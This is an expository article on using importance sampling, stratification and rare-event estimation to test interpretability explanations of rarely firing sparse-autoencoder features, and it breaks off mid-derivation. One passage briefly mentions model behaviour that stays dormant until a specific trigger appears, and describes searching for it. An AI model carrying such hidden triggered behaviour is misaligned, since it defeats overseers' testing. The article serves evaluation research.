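# Importance sampling and rare-event methods for testing interpretability claims about rarely active features

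## Why rarely active features are barely tested, and how weighted sampling works

Importance sampling is a method for estimating an average over one distribution from samples of another. Statisticians use it when the cases that matter are too rare to turn up in an ordinary random sample, such as an insurance company's failure or a power grid blackout. They sample from a distribution in which those cases are common and weight each sample to correct for the change in distribution. It is one of a family of rare-event methods, which aim to measure small probabilities without waiting for the event to happen by chance.

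Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network, and it often produces claims that a particular internal unit responds to a particular kind of input. Researchers usually check such a claim on ordinary text or images, which works well enough for units that respond to common things. But many units respond to one word in a hundred thousand or fewer, so an ordinary sample contains almost no examples to check the claim against.

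### Features and explanations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer computes a long list of numbers, called its activations. A *feature* is a direction or unit in those activations that someone claims represents something. A feature can be a single neuron, but neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers now get many of their features from *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to reconstruct a model's activations from a few features in a large dictionary.

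*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a large public set of these autoencoders, built for Google's Gemma 3 models. An encoder turns an activation vector $a$ into a much longer vector $z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,a + b_{enc})$, and a decoder reconstructs $a$ as $\hat a = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is one direction in the dictionary. The function $\sigma$ sets every entry below a threshold to zero, and training penalises the number of nonzero entries. A feature *fires* on a token when its entry in $z$ is above zero, and its *firing rate* is the share of tokens on which it fires.

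Features fire rarely because sparse autoencoders are designed to activate only a few features from a large dictionary on each token. The average firing rate is the number of features active per token divided by the size of the dictionary. The widest autoencoders in *Gemma Scope 2* have about a million features, with roughly 10, 50 or 150 active per token. With 10 active, the average feature fires on about one token in 100,000.

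Most features may well fire less often than that average. Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a small autoencoder with 2,048 features, of which 256 are active on each token. About 75% of its features were active less than a tenth as often as they would be if all features were used equally, although over 99% were active at least once in a million tokens. This dictionary is so dense that even a feature in that 75% can fire on one token in a hundred, so the rates do not carry over to the large autoencoders, though the uneven distribution might. Baker and Li also point out that larger dictionaries hold more specific features, such as one for commas rather than one for all punctuation. More of the features researchers want to explain are therefore rarely active as dictionaries grow.

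An *explanation* is a short description of what makes a feature fire, such as "names of industrial solvents". It can be too broad or too narrow, and *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses two measures to separate these faults. *Recall* is the share of the feature's activations that the explanation covers, P(concept | firing). *Precision* is the share of inputs matching the explanation on which the feature fires, P(firing | concept). In the paper's example, a unit that fires on pets is shown pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The explanation "pet" has a recall and a precision of 1. "Animal" also has a recall of 1, but its precision is one half because the unit doesn't fire on the three wild animals. "Dog" has a precision of 1 but a recall of two thirds, because it leaves out the cat.

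*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) uses *recall* for what is called precision here, and vice versa, because it treats the concept as the truth and the firing as the prediction. Some papers use "specificity" for roughly what recall means here and "sensitivity" for roughly what precision means.

Rarity also makes some of the metrics used to score explanations misleading. Suppose a feature fires on one token in 100,000, and an explanation matches all of those tokens plus an equal number of wrong ones. The explanation's precision is one half, but its accuracy, the share of tokens on which explanation and feature agree, is still 99.999%. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 metrics by doubling or halving the set of inputs that a correct explanation covers and checking whether the score fell. When the unit fired rarely, accuracy and several other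 familiar metrics gave the doubled set nearly the same score as the correct one. Five metrics passed both tests, including intersection over union, which is the number of inputs where the concept is present and the unit fires, divided by the number where at least one of these is true.

### The error of plain sampling

A good metric still needs data. Suppose an event has probability $p$ per token and a researcher draws $n$ tokens independently at random. The share of hits is an unbiased estimate of $p$ with variance $p(1-p)/n$. Taking the square root and dividing by $p$ gives the relative error,

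$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}.$$

For small $p$, the relative error is close to $1/\sqrt{np}$, where $np$ is the expected number of hits. A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 100 hits, which requires about $100/p$ tokens. In *Monte Carlo*, a set of lecture slides on importance sampling, Owen (2018) calculates that an event with a probability of one in a billion would need around a hundred billion samples.

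A sample with no hits still puts an upper limit on $p$. The chance of no hits in $n$ draws is $(1-p)^n$, which drops below 5% once $p$ exceeds about $3/n$, so the limit is about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. A million tokens with no hits are therefore compatible with an event that happens, on average, twice in every million.

The feature that fires on one token in 100,000 appears about 10 times in a million tokens. Suppose 5% of its firings have a second, unrelated meaning. Those firings occur about once in two million tokens, so the researcher needs about 6 million tokens for a 95% chance of seeing one. Measuring the second meaning's share to within about 10% of its true value takes hundreds of millions. These figures assume that tokens are independent, which is optimistic. A feature for an obscure mineral may fire forty times in one article about it and then not again for a very long time, and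 those forty firings provide much less evidence than forty from different articles.

Published evaluations use samples of about this size or smaller. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) writes its explanations from about 500,000 tokens and tests them on about 500,000 more. The protocol allows up to 30 firing examples for writing an explanation and up to 50 for testing it, but the example feature would fire only about five times in each set. Other pipelines leave rare features out. *DLM-Scope* (2026), which applies sparse autoencoders to language models that generate text by diffusion, collects 5 million tokens and drops any feature with fewer than 15 estimated activations, or three per million tokens. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) require 15 firing examples from 2 million tokens. They note that this biases their results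 towards common features and may miss important rare ones.

Dropping these features is defensible, since a score from three examples would be mostly noise, but it means the published averages describe the better-sampled part of the dictionary. Fifteen examples is also a small sample. Even if they were drawn at random from the feature's firings, they would have a 46% chance of missing a second meaning that accounts for 5% of those firings.

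### Importance sampling

Write $P(x)$ for the *target distribution*, the distribution of inputs, interventions or outputs that the claim is about. Write $f(x)$ for the quantity to average; for a rare event, $f(x)$ is 1 if the event happens on $x$ and 0 otherwise. The aim is $\mu = \sum_x P(x) f(x)$. Choose a second distribution $Q(x)$, the *proposal distribution*, that makes the event common. Multiplying and dividing by $Q$ changes nothing:

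$$\mu = \sum_x P(x) f(x) = \sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,f(x).$$

The right-hand side is an average over $Q$. So one can sample $x_1,\dots,x_n$ from $Q$, give each the *importance weight* $w(x) = P(x)/Q(x)$, and estimate $\mu$ by

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i) f(x_i).$$

An input that the proposal makes a thousand times more common than it is under $P$ gets a weight of one thousandth. The estimate is unbiased as long as $Q(x)$ is positive wherever $P(x)f(x)$ is not zero, a condition Owen and Zhou (2020) state for the same estimator. If the condition fails, the sum leaves out part of the event, and the omission cannot be detected from the sample because the proposal never produces an input from that part.

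The variance shows what a good proposal looks like:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_x \frac{P(x)^2 f(x)^2}{Q(x)} - \mu^2\right).$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum in the bracket is at least $\left(\sum_x P(x)|f(x)|\right)^2$. It reaches that minimum when $Q(x)$ is proportional to $P(x)|f(x)|$, the target probability times the size of the measured quantity. If $f$ is never negative, every weighted sample then equals $\mu$ and the variance is zero. We can't use this proposal directly, because normalising it requires the unknown $\mu$, but it is a useful guide. For a rare event, the ideal proposal is the target distribution restricted to inputs where the event happens, keeping their natural proportions. If a feature fires on both solvents and a certain surname, the proposal should favour both.

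Dividing by $Q$ can make the estimate unreliable. If the proposal gives some part of the event far too little probability, inputs from that part seldom appear, and when one does, its weight is enormous. This is called *under-coverage*. Owen demonstrates it with two independent Gaussian variables and the event that the larger of them exceeds 6. Either variable is equally likely to cause the event. A popular adaptive method, which keeps moving its proposal towards the hits it has found so far, settles on one variable and gives an estimate of about half the true probability. The estimator is still unbiased in theory, because a Gaussian proposal is positive everywhere and so always meets the support condition, but the samples that would supply the missing half almost never appear.

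A standard warning light is the *effective sample size*,

$$n_e = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which equals $n$ when all weights are the same and approaches 1 when a single weight dwarfs the rest. The idea behind it, as Elvira (2018) describes it, is a ratio of variances: how many plain samples would have done as well. In Owen's worked example a software project consists of ten tasks with random durations, and the question is how likely the project is to run past 70 days. Plain sampling gave 2 overruns in 10,000 trials. A first proposal stretched every task fourfold. Out of 10,000 samples the effective sample size was 4.9, and one sample held 43% of the total weight. Stretching only the four tasks that determine the finishing date worked far better. With 200,000 samples it gave a probability of 3.2 in 100,000, with a standard error of about 1% and a variance some 1,200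 times lower than plain sampling would have had. The two hits in the plain run had suggested a probability six times too high.

That improvement came from knowing how the project was structured. Stretching all ten tasks also made overruns common, but it distorted six durations that had little to do with the overrun, and each distortion spread the weights further. This problem is worse for long texts. Owen quotes a result of Chatterjee and Diaconis that, for a generic $f$, the required number of samples grows like the exponential of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between target and proposal, which measures how far apart the two distributions are. For text, this divergence adds up token by token, so a divergence of 0.1 per token becomes 10 over a hundred tokens, and $e^{10}$ is about 22,000.

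A simple precaution against a badly chosen proposal is a *defensive mixture*, which draws a fraction $\alpha$ of the samples from the target itself. No weight can then exceed $1/\alpha$, so for a rare event the variance is at most about $1/\alpha$ times that of plain sampling.

Sometimes a researcher knows $P$ only up to a constant factor. The usual remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$:

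$$\tilde\mu = \frac{\sum_i w_i f(x_i)}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The unknown constant cancels. This *self-normalised* estimate is slightly biased, because the expected value of a ratio is not the ratio of the expected values. With well-behaved weights, though, the bias shrinks like $1/n$ and the random error like $1/\sqrt n$, so the bias is usually the smaller of the two unless the sample is very small. Self-normalising also requires $Q$ to be positive wherever $P$ is, even on inputs where $f$ is zero, since those inputs enter the denominator. The variance can no longer reach zero. The best self-normalised proposal for a rare event puts half its samples on the event and half off it, which leaves a relative error of about $2/\sqrt n$ however rare the event is. A relative error of 10% would then take 400 samples, compared with $100/p$ for plain sampling.

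### Stratification and the leaky proxy

*Stratification* reaches a similar end with less machinery. The researcher divides the population into groups, samples each group separately, and combines the results by the groups' true shares. If group $h$ makes up a share $W_h$ of the population, and $n_h$ samples from it have the average $\bar f_h$, then

$$\hat\mu = \sum_h W_h \bar f_h, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \sum_h \frac{W_h^2\,\sigma_h^2}{n_h},$$

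where $\sigma_h^2$ is the variance of $f$ within the group. Giving each group samples in proportion to its share never does worse than plain sampling. The optimal allocation makes $n_h$ proportional to $W_h\sigma_h$, so large groups and mixed groups get more, and the variance falls to $\left(\sum_h W_h\sigma_h\right)^2/n$. If labels cost more in one group than in another, one also divides by the square root of the cost. A group in which $f$ never varies needs no samples at all. To use that fact, of course, one has to know it.

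In practice, researchers form the groups using a proxy, a test that approximates the label with less work, such as a keyword search, a small classifier, or the activation of the feature itself. Proxies miss some events. Suppose the event has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the proxy flags 0.1% of the corpus and catches 90% of the events. Then 9% of the flagged inputs are events, compared with about 1 in 100,000 of the rest. The researcher labels 500 inputs from each group.

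The flagged group adds $0.001^2 \times 0.09 \times 0.91/500$ to the variance, about $1.6\times10^{-10}$. The unflagged group adds about $10^{-5}/500$, or $2\times10^{-8}$, over a hundred times as much. The total is about a fifth of the $10^{-7}$ that 1,000 plain samples would give. A proxy that flags the same share of the corpus and misses nothing would eliminate the second term and reduce the variance about 550-fold, so 10% leakage removes about 99% of the benefit.

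| Events the proxy catches | Variance gain over 1,000 plain samples | True relative error | Typical run: estimate as a share of the truth, and its apparent relative error | Runs that meet a missed event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | about 550-fold | 13% | 1.00, 13% | none |
| 99% | about 46-fold | 47% | 0.99, 13% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 90% | about 5-fold | 142% | 0.90, 14% | 1 in 200 |
| 50% | none | 316% | 0.50, 19% | 1 in 40 |

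The last two columns are troubling. In 199 of 200 runs with the 90% proxy, the unflagged sample contains none of the events the proxy missed. The researcher finds around 45 events among the flagged inputs and none elsewhere, and computes a standard error of 14%, a tenth of the true one. In the remaining run, one event appears among the 500 unflagged inputs. Each of those inputs represents 0.2% of the corpus, so this event adds 0.002 to the estimate and makes it about 20 times too high. The average over all runs is correct, as expected in theory, but no single run resembles that average. A researcher who got the high estimate would probably suspect a labelling mistake, and discarding it would turn an unbiased method into one that always underestimates.

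The effective sample size doesn't detect this problem, because it depends only on the weights, and the problem is how the weights line up with the event. With weights of about 0.002 for flagged inputs and 2 for unflagged ones, it is 501 out of 1,000 for both the perfect proxy and the one that misses half the events. Checking the products $w_i f(x_i)$ is better, since in the one bad run a single input supplies over 95% of the total, but in the other 199 runs the products look normal too.

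Allocating the labels optimally for the 90% proxy raises the gain only from 5-fold to a little over 8-fold. This allocation sends about 83 of the 1,000 labels to the flagged group and the other 917 to inputs where events are almost absent. If the proxy misses a share $m$ of the events, no allocation can raise the gain much above $1/m$, because the missed events are no easier to find than before. A proxy's value therefore depends on its miss rate, and measuring that rate means searching the unflagged inputs for rare events, which is the problem the proxy was supposed to avoid. A researcher can sometimes get around this problem with a second proxy that fails for different reasons, or with a smaller corpus that already has complete labels.

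### What is rare and what is costly

Testing an explanation requires measuring whether the feature fires on an input and judging whether the input contains the concept. A computer can do the first for millions of tokens by running the network. The second needs a person or a second model, and is far more expensive. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that having three people label every image in their test set would cost around 600 US dollars for a single pair of neuron and explanation.

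Recall is a share of the feature's firings, so a researcher can estimate it by scanning a very large corpus, keeping every firing, and labeling a random selection. A rarer feature then requires more computing time but no more labels. For example, a feature active on one token in 100,000 fires about a thousand times in a hundred million tokens. If a second meaning accounts for 5% of those firings, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including it. The sample has to be random or weighted, because the strongest firings alone would miss a second meaning that activates the feature weakly.

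Precision is harder, because it concerns inputs that contain the concept whether or not the feature fires, and no scan of activations finds those. By Bayes' rule,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{recall}\times\text{firing rate}}{\text{P(concept)}},$$

and the first two quantities are cheap to estimate. The frequency of the concept is a rare-event probability of just the kind in the leaky-proxy example. Suppose a concept occurs on one token in 100,000 and the feature fires on exactly half of those tokens. A researcher who labels 1,000 tokens on which the feature is off has about a 0.5% chance of meeting a missed instance. In nearly every run the precision appears to be 1, when the truth is one half. The honest reading of zero in 1,000 is a bound of 0.3% on the rate of misses, and that is compatible with a precision as low as 0.2%.

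The difficulty eases when a program can recognise the concept. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) studied a feature that fires on a repeated token if "board" followed an earlier occurrence, so that "board" might be expected again. A few lines of code can find that pattern, so they checked both whether the pattern was present when the feature fired and whether the feature fired when the pattern was present. In a million tokens they found 68 on which the pattern was present but the feature was silent, and they read all 68 by hand. In these cases "board" was not a sensible next word, often because another word fit better. This could count in the feature's favour or suggest that the explanation was slightly too broad. Few explanations allow misses to be examined this way, since most concepts have no such program.

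Where no program exists, a language model can write inputs that contain the concept. Tian and colleagues gave a model 15 examples on which a feature fires, asked it for ten similar texts, and counted how many made the feature fire. Among 1,347 features whose explanations had scored at least 0.9 in a standard automated test, 82 fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor writing does not seem to be the cause, because human judges called 79% of a sample of the failed texts indistinguishable from real firing examples, compared with 83% of actual firing examples. The test covered only features that passed the frequency filter, so rarer ones could do better or worse. The shares are also not importance-weighted, so they describe how a feature behaves on the texts that one model tends to write from those examples. If the examples all show one meaning of a feature, the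 new texts presumably will too.

Some events occur in no available corpus. A model may have a behaviour that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears in its input, or a probability of some harmful output so small that no feasible number of runs would produce it. Reweighting a corpus cannot help, because weights apply only to inputs already in it, so the support condition fails. The researcher has to generate the inputs or outputs instead, either by sampling from a proposal or by running a staged search such as multilevel splitting, which works towards the event through a series of easier thresholds. The researcher also has to choose the target distribution as well as the proposal. Saying that an event occurs in one in a billion random token strings is a very different claim about a model from saying that it occurs in one in a billion user messages. Importance weights can correct towards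 either distribution only once its probabilities have been specified.

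## Sampling by activation level when scoring automated explanations

There are too many features for people to examine a million of them by hand, so researchers have language models write and grade the explanations. The grade depends on which inputs the grading model sees. Most pipelines select those inputs partly by whether the feature fires and how strongly, which is a kind of stratification. Researchers usually report the results without weighting each group by how common it is in the data.

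### The standard pipeline

OpenAI researchers introduced this approach in 2023 for individual neurons. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen et al., 2025) adapted it to sparse autoencoders and made it much cheaper. Later studies have reused that paper's scoring methods.

Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a public training corpus, through the model and recorded where each feature fired. For each feature, they then showed a language model 40 passages of 32 tokens each in which the feature was active, with the firing tokens marked and their activation strengths listed. The language model wrote a short explanation of the feature, at a cost of about 200 US dollars per million features.

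A scoring model then receives the explanation and a set of new contexts, and predicts where the feature fires. In *detection*, it predicts whether the feature fires anywhere in a context. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in the context are marked, and the model predicts whether they are the ones on which the feature fires. In *simulation*, the older method, the model predicts the activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Scoring 100,000 features on 100 contexts each with Llama 3.1 70B costs about $590 by detection and at least $3,600 by simulation.

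Because simulation takes a lot of compute, researchers used few contexts per feature, typically those with the strongest activations plus some random ones. This is importance sampling without the weights. Paulo and colleagues say this way of choosing contexts reduces variance with little compute but introduces bias.

Their own tests used 100 firing and 100 silent contexts per feature. With the 40 contexts used to write the explanation, each feature needs about 140 firing contexts, more than many features have. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, on average 30% of the features in a layer fired at most 200 times in the 10 million tokens, and 15% never fired. A feature active on one token in 100,000 would fire about 100 times, too few to fill both sets. In one group of experiments, which artificially strengthened features, they dropped every feature that fired on fewer than 200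 tokens.

These shares depend on the text as well as on the features. Paulo and colleagues measured them with passages of 256 tokens. With passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training, only 5% of the features never fired. On the Pile, which is closer to the autoencoder's training data, only 1% never fired even with 256-token passages, and the share with fewer than 200 activations fell to 15%. A feature's firing rate therefore depends on the target distribution, and a feature that looks dead on one corpus can be active on another.

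### What activation deciles fix

An explanation written from a feature's strongest activations may describe only those. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature whose strongest contexts concern buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. The explanation generated from these contexts alone described the concept of a buffer. Sampling contexts from the whole range of activations added "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy" to the explanation and raised its detection accuracy from 0.74 to 0.93. Wider sampling can also make an explanation worse. Another feature's strongest contexts were plainly about food, and the explanation based on them scored 0.89. The explanation based on the full range was a vague one about prepositions and articles, and it scored 0.54, close to guessing.

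To cover the whole range, Paulo and colleagues sorted each feature's nonzero activations by strength, divided them into ten equal groups (deciles), and tested on ten contexts from each. Each decile contains a tenth of the firings, so equal samples represent the deciles in proportion to their size. The 100 firing contexts therefore need no weights, and the plain average over them is an unbiased estimate of recall.

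Sampling by decile is only slightly better than taking a random sample of the firings, though. Suppose recall rises in equal steps from 50% in the weakest decile to 95% in the strongest. Stratifying then reduces the variance of the estimated recall by only about a tenth, because most of the variation is within the deciles. Decile sampling also adds little when choosing contexts for writing explanations. Over about 500 features, median fuzzing accuracy was 0.73 for explanations written from the strongest activations alone, 0.76 for random samples and 0.77 for decile samples, so random sampling achieved most of the gain.

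Scoring by decile shows where an explanation fails. Explanations written from the strongest activations were better at ruling out contexts where the feature was inactive, but their accuracy fell faster in the weaker deciles. A test using only strong activations would have missed this, because it would have covered only the part of the range the explanations were written from.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) uses activation deciles to study features without writing explanations. An evaluator sees five contexts. Four come from the same activation decile of one feature, and the fifth is an intruder where that feature is inactive but another is active. The score is how often the evaluator finds the intruder, and guessing would succeed 20% of the time. On 56 features from a small language model, SmolLM2 135M, people found the intruder 65% of the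 time overall and 78% of the time in the strongest deciles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores.

They also tried intruders from a different decile of the same feature. If a feature only marked whether one concept was present, its weak and strong contexts would look alike and the evaluator could only guess. With four contexts from the strongest decile and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B picked out the intruder 51% of the time. With four from the weakest and one from the strongest, it did so about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. This is good evidence that activation strength and meaning are related in many features, which is the reason to stratify by strength.

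But a second meaning can occur at all levels of activation. The feature from the previous section has an unrelated second meaning in 5% of its firings. If these firings are spread evenly over the deciles, the 40 contexts used for writing the explanation have about a 13% chance of containing none of them. If the explanation omits the second meaning, about five of the 200 test contexts will probably reveal this, lowering accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, which is too little to stand out. The intruder test is no better at revealing the omission, because all four contexts show the main meaning 81% of the time. An evaluator who solved only those cases would still put the feature in the band that Paulo and Belrose call very highly interpretable, which starts at 80%.

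Deciles also divide only the firings in the corpus, so they leave out any response to a trigger that the corpus doesn't contain. All the inputs on which the feature doesn't fire, well over 99.9% of the text for most features, remain in a single group.

### The bias of balanced test sets

Paulo and colleagues note that detection includes contexts where the feature doesn't fire, so it measures precision as well as recall. But this precision applies only to the test set, where the feature fires in half the contexts. That proportion is very different in ordinary text, so the precision is too.

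If a feature fires on one context in 100,000, and an explanation matches one context in 1,000, including all those on which the feature fires, then the explanation's precision is 1%, because the feature is silent on 99 of every 100 matching contexts. A test of this explanation might use 50 firing contexts and 50 random silent ones, with a scoring model that applies the explanation correctly. All the firing contexts match. Each silent context has about a 0.00099 chance of matching, so the chance that none of the 50 does is $(1-0.00099)^{50}$, or about 95%. The explanation therefore gets a perfect score in about 19 tests out of 20, despite its 1% precision. In the remaining test it usually makes one mistake and scores 99%.

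The correction uses the formulas for stratified sampling. Let $\pi$ be the firing rate, $r$ the recall, and $q$ the share of silent contexts that match the explanation. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + q(1-\pi)}, \qquad \text{precision in a balanced set} = \frac{r}{r+q}.$$

The balanced formula does not contain the firing rate at all. In the example it gives 99.9%.

Reweighting removes the bias, but the resulting estimate is almost uninformative. Each of the 50 silent contexts represents 2% of all text, while each firing context represents 0.00002%. With no matches among the silent contexts, the estimate of $q$ is zero and the estimated precision is 100%. With one match, the estimate of $q$ is 2% and the estimated precision is 0.05%, which is 20 times lower than the true 1%. No result gives an estimate near the true value. At 95% confidence, zero matches in 50 are compatible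 with any $q$ up to 5.8%, and therefore with any precision from 0.017% to 100%.

The table shows how slowly this improves with more silent contexts. It assumes perfect recall and a firing rate of one in 100,000.

| Random silent contexts, none matching | Lowest precision still compatible (95% confidence) | Chance that the explanation with 1% precision passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.017% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.034% | 91% |
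| 1,000 | 0.33% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 3.2% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 300,000 | 50% | practically none |

A few thousand silent contexts are enough to expose the flaw in this explanation, but showing that an explanation is right even half the time takes about 300,000 of them. At Paulo and colleagues' detection prices for Llama 70B, that would cost around $18 per feature, or $1.8 million for 100,000 features. The usual test scores that many features for $590.

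A balanced test also gets easier as features get rarer, since random text contains fewer near misses for a more specific concept. That complicates comparisons between dictionaries. Paulo and colleagues found a median detection accuracy of 0.74 for their dictionary of 131,000 features and 0.70 for one of 16,000. The larger dictionary's features may be easier to explain, but some of the difference could arise because the contexts where they are inactive are easier to rule out.

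Several pipelines report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a random firing context gets a higher score than a random silent one. Switching to AUROC does not help, because it doesn't depend on the firing rate either. The explanation with 1% precision has an AUROC of 0.9995.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, discuss a case from the 2023 neuron work in which a feature fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that covered every use of "stop" got a high score. The explanation has perfect recall, and a test that contains few other uses of "stop" can't show that it is too broad. For instance, if one in 300 contexts where the feature is silent contained the word, a random sample of 50 such contexts would include no uses of it about 85% of the time. Gao and colleagues warn that this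 kind of failure becomes more severe as autoencoders grow and features become more specific.

Gao and colleagues' solution was to use explanations that a program can check. For each firing, they looked for the shortest piece of text that still made the feature fire at half strength or more, then tested which of its tokens could be replaced by a wildcard. The resulting patterns form the explanation. A program can find every match in a corpus, so precision is easy to measure, as it was for the "board" feature in the previous section. One feature's patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while another's had 0.06 and 0.05. Token patterns can't express ideas like "sarcastic praise", and Gao and colleagues leave the precision of explanations in ordinary English as an open problem.

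For those, a researcher could at least sample from the matches rather than the silent contexts. A handful of matches gives a better estimate of precision than hundreds of random contexts. In the example, a scoring model would have to read about 5,000 random contexts to find five matches, which would cost around 30 cents. If the feature is silent on all five, its precision is below 45% at 95% confidence. The method is cheap only when the explanation is much too broad, because an explanation that matches just one context in 100,000 requires a hundred times as much reading to find five matches.

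### Hard negatives

Another way to find mistakes is to choose silent contexts on which the explanation is likely to fail, which machine learning researchers call *hard negatives*. Paulo and colleagues explain that random silent contexts rarely contain the token a feature responds to, so they can't show whether the feature fires on that token in every context or only in some.

Paulo and colleagues propose finding better counterexamples through features with similar directions. Large dictionaries often split one broad feature into several specific ones whose decoder directions have a high cosine similarity. Contexts on which a neighbouring feature fires and the target feature doesn't can serve as counterexamples. If the dictionary had a feature for other uses of "stop", for example, its contexts would show that the explanation for the "don't stop" feature was too broad. Paulo and colleagues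 did not run this test, but they cite two reports from 2024 in which a significant fraction of explanations could not distinguish features with similar directions. Paulo and Belrose also take their intruders from contexts on which other features fire, but those can be any features in the dictionary, so most intruders are probably easy to identify.

An unweighted test with hard negatives, unlike one with random negatives, estimates how often the explanation matches contexts where a neighbouring feature fires and the target is silent. The explanation's precision also depends on how common those contexts are. Suppose two features each fire on one context in 100,000. Each feature's explanation matches all the contexts where the feature fires, half of those where only a neighbour fires, and nothing else. The neighbour-only contexts make up one in 10,000 of all contexts for the first feature and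 one in a million for the second. In a test with 50 firing contexts and 50 hard negatives, both explanations have an expected accuracy of 75%, but their precision over all text is 17% for the first and 95% for the second.

Researchers can measure the missing number, how often the neighbour fires without the target, by running the model over a large corpus without labelling anything. They can then treat the neighbour contexts as a stratum and weight its errors by its true share of the corpus. Apart from sampling error, this gives an upper limit on precision, because false matches elsewhere can only lower it. It gives no useful lower limit, because the rest of the text where the target is silent is a huge stratum that has barely been tested.

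Similar directions are only one proxy for a likely mistake, and they would miss an explanation that is too broad in a direction for which the dictionary has no feature. Text similarity might catch some of these explanations. Paulo and colleagues scored explanations with a small embedding model, which turns texts into vectors so that related ones lie close together, at about 50 dollars per 100,000 features. Such a model could also rank silent contexts by their similarity to the explanation, and those ranks could define strata to sample more or less heavily.

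### How much a score depends on the draw

Besides the bias from the test's composition, scores vary because each run uses different examples. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (July 2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues measured this variation for autoencoders on two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They changed the corpus, the random draw of firing examples, the model that writes the explanation, and the wording of the explanation, and compared the effects with those of changing the autoencoder's architecture. They scored around 250 features in most conditions.

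Their main measure is the *intraclass correlation*,

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features. A value near 1 means that a feature keeps roughly the same score when the pipeline changes, and values below 0.5 conventionally count as poor. Besides the three methods described above, they used *purity*, which measures whether high activations occur only on the concept. Each cell gives the value for Pythia-160M and then for Apertus-8B.

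| What changes | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explaining model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

The draw of examples accounts for 59% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia-160M, while the architecture accounts for less than 7%. The architecture's largest share anywhere is 11%, for detection on Apertus-8B, where the corpus accounts for 50%. Some of the difference in scores between corpora could be legitimate, since a feature for legal terms may well look different on computer code. This doesn't explain differences between two draws from the same corpus. It is also a weak explanation for differences between the Pile and C4,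 which are both general collections of text, yet the ten best features by simulation score on one overlapped with the ten best on the other less than chance would predict.

Mean detection scores on Pythia-160M varied only between 0.655 and 0.688 over four corpora, because averaging over hundreds of features cancels most of the noise in the individual scores. A claim about a whole dictionary can therefore be fairly stable even when claims about its single features are not. Small tests probably explain part of the noise. If the true accuracy is 75%, a test on ten firing and ten silent contexts has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, compared with 3 points for the 200 contexts that Paulo and colleagues used. The ICC can also be low because the features' true scores are similar, so that noise makes up most of the variance. The study used one scoring model and one layer of each language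 model, so the exact percentages may not hold for other pipelines.

More recent results show that scores can change when the explaining and scoring models swap roles. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan scored the 100 most important features of an autoencoder on Pythia-1.4B, before and after removing the direction that carries most of the variance in its training data. With Qwen2.5-32B writing the explanations and Mistral Small scoring them, the mean AUROC rose from 0.551 to 0.732. With the roles reversed, it rose from 0.669 to 0.743. The improvement is more credible because it appeared both times, but its size depended on which model wrote the explanations and which scored them. For the original autoencoder, swapping the models changed the score by 0.118, more than the 0.074 improvement under the reversed roles. All these scores used random inactive contexts.

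Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with several draws, and distrusting scores whose ICC is below 0.5 or whose top features overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance. This is a sensible check for noise, but as they point out, passing it does not show that a score is valid. It can't detect a bias that all the draws share, so the explanation with 1% precision would get a perfect score every time.

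### Rare tokens and missing features

Some studies avoid written explanations by linking each feature to a single token. A common score for such a link is the likelihood ratio $P(\text{token} \mid \text{fires})/P(\text{token})$, which is how much more common the token is when the feature fires. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes how this score breaks down on rare tokens. Suppose that a token occurs $c$ times among $N$ tokens, and that a feature fires $m$ times, including on all $c$ of these occurrences. The ratio is

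$$\frac{c/m}{c/N} = \frac{N}{m},$$

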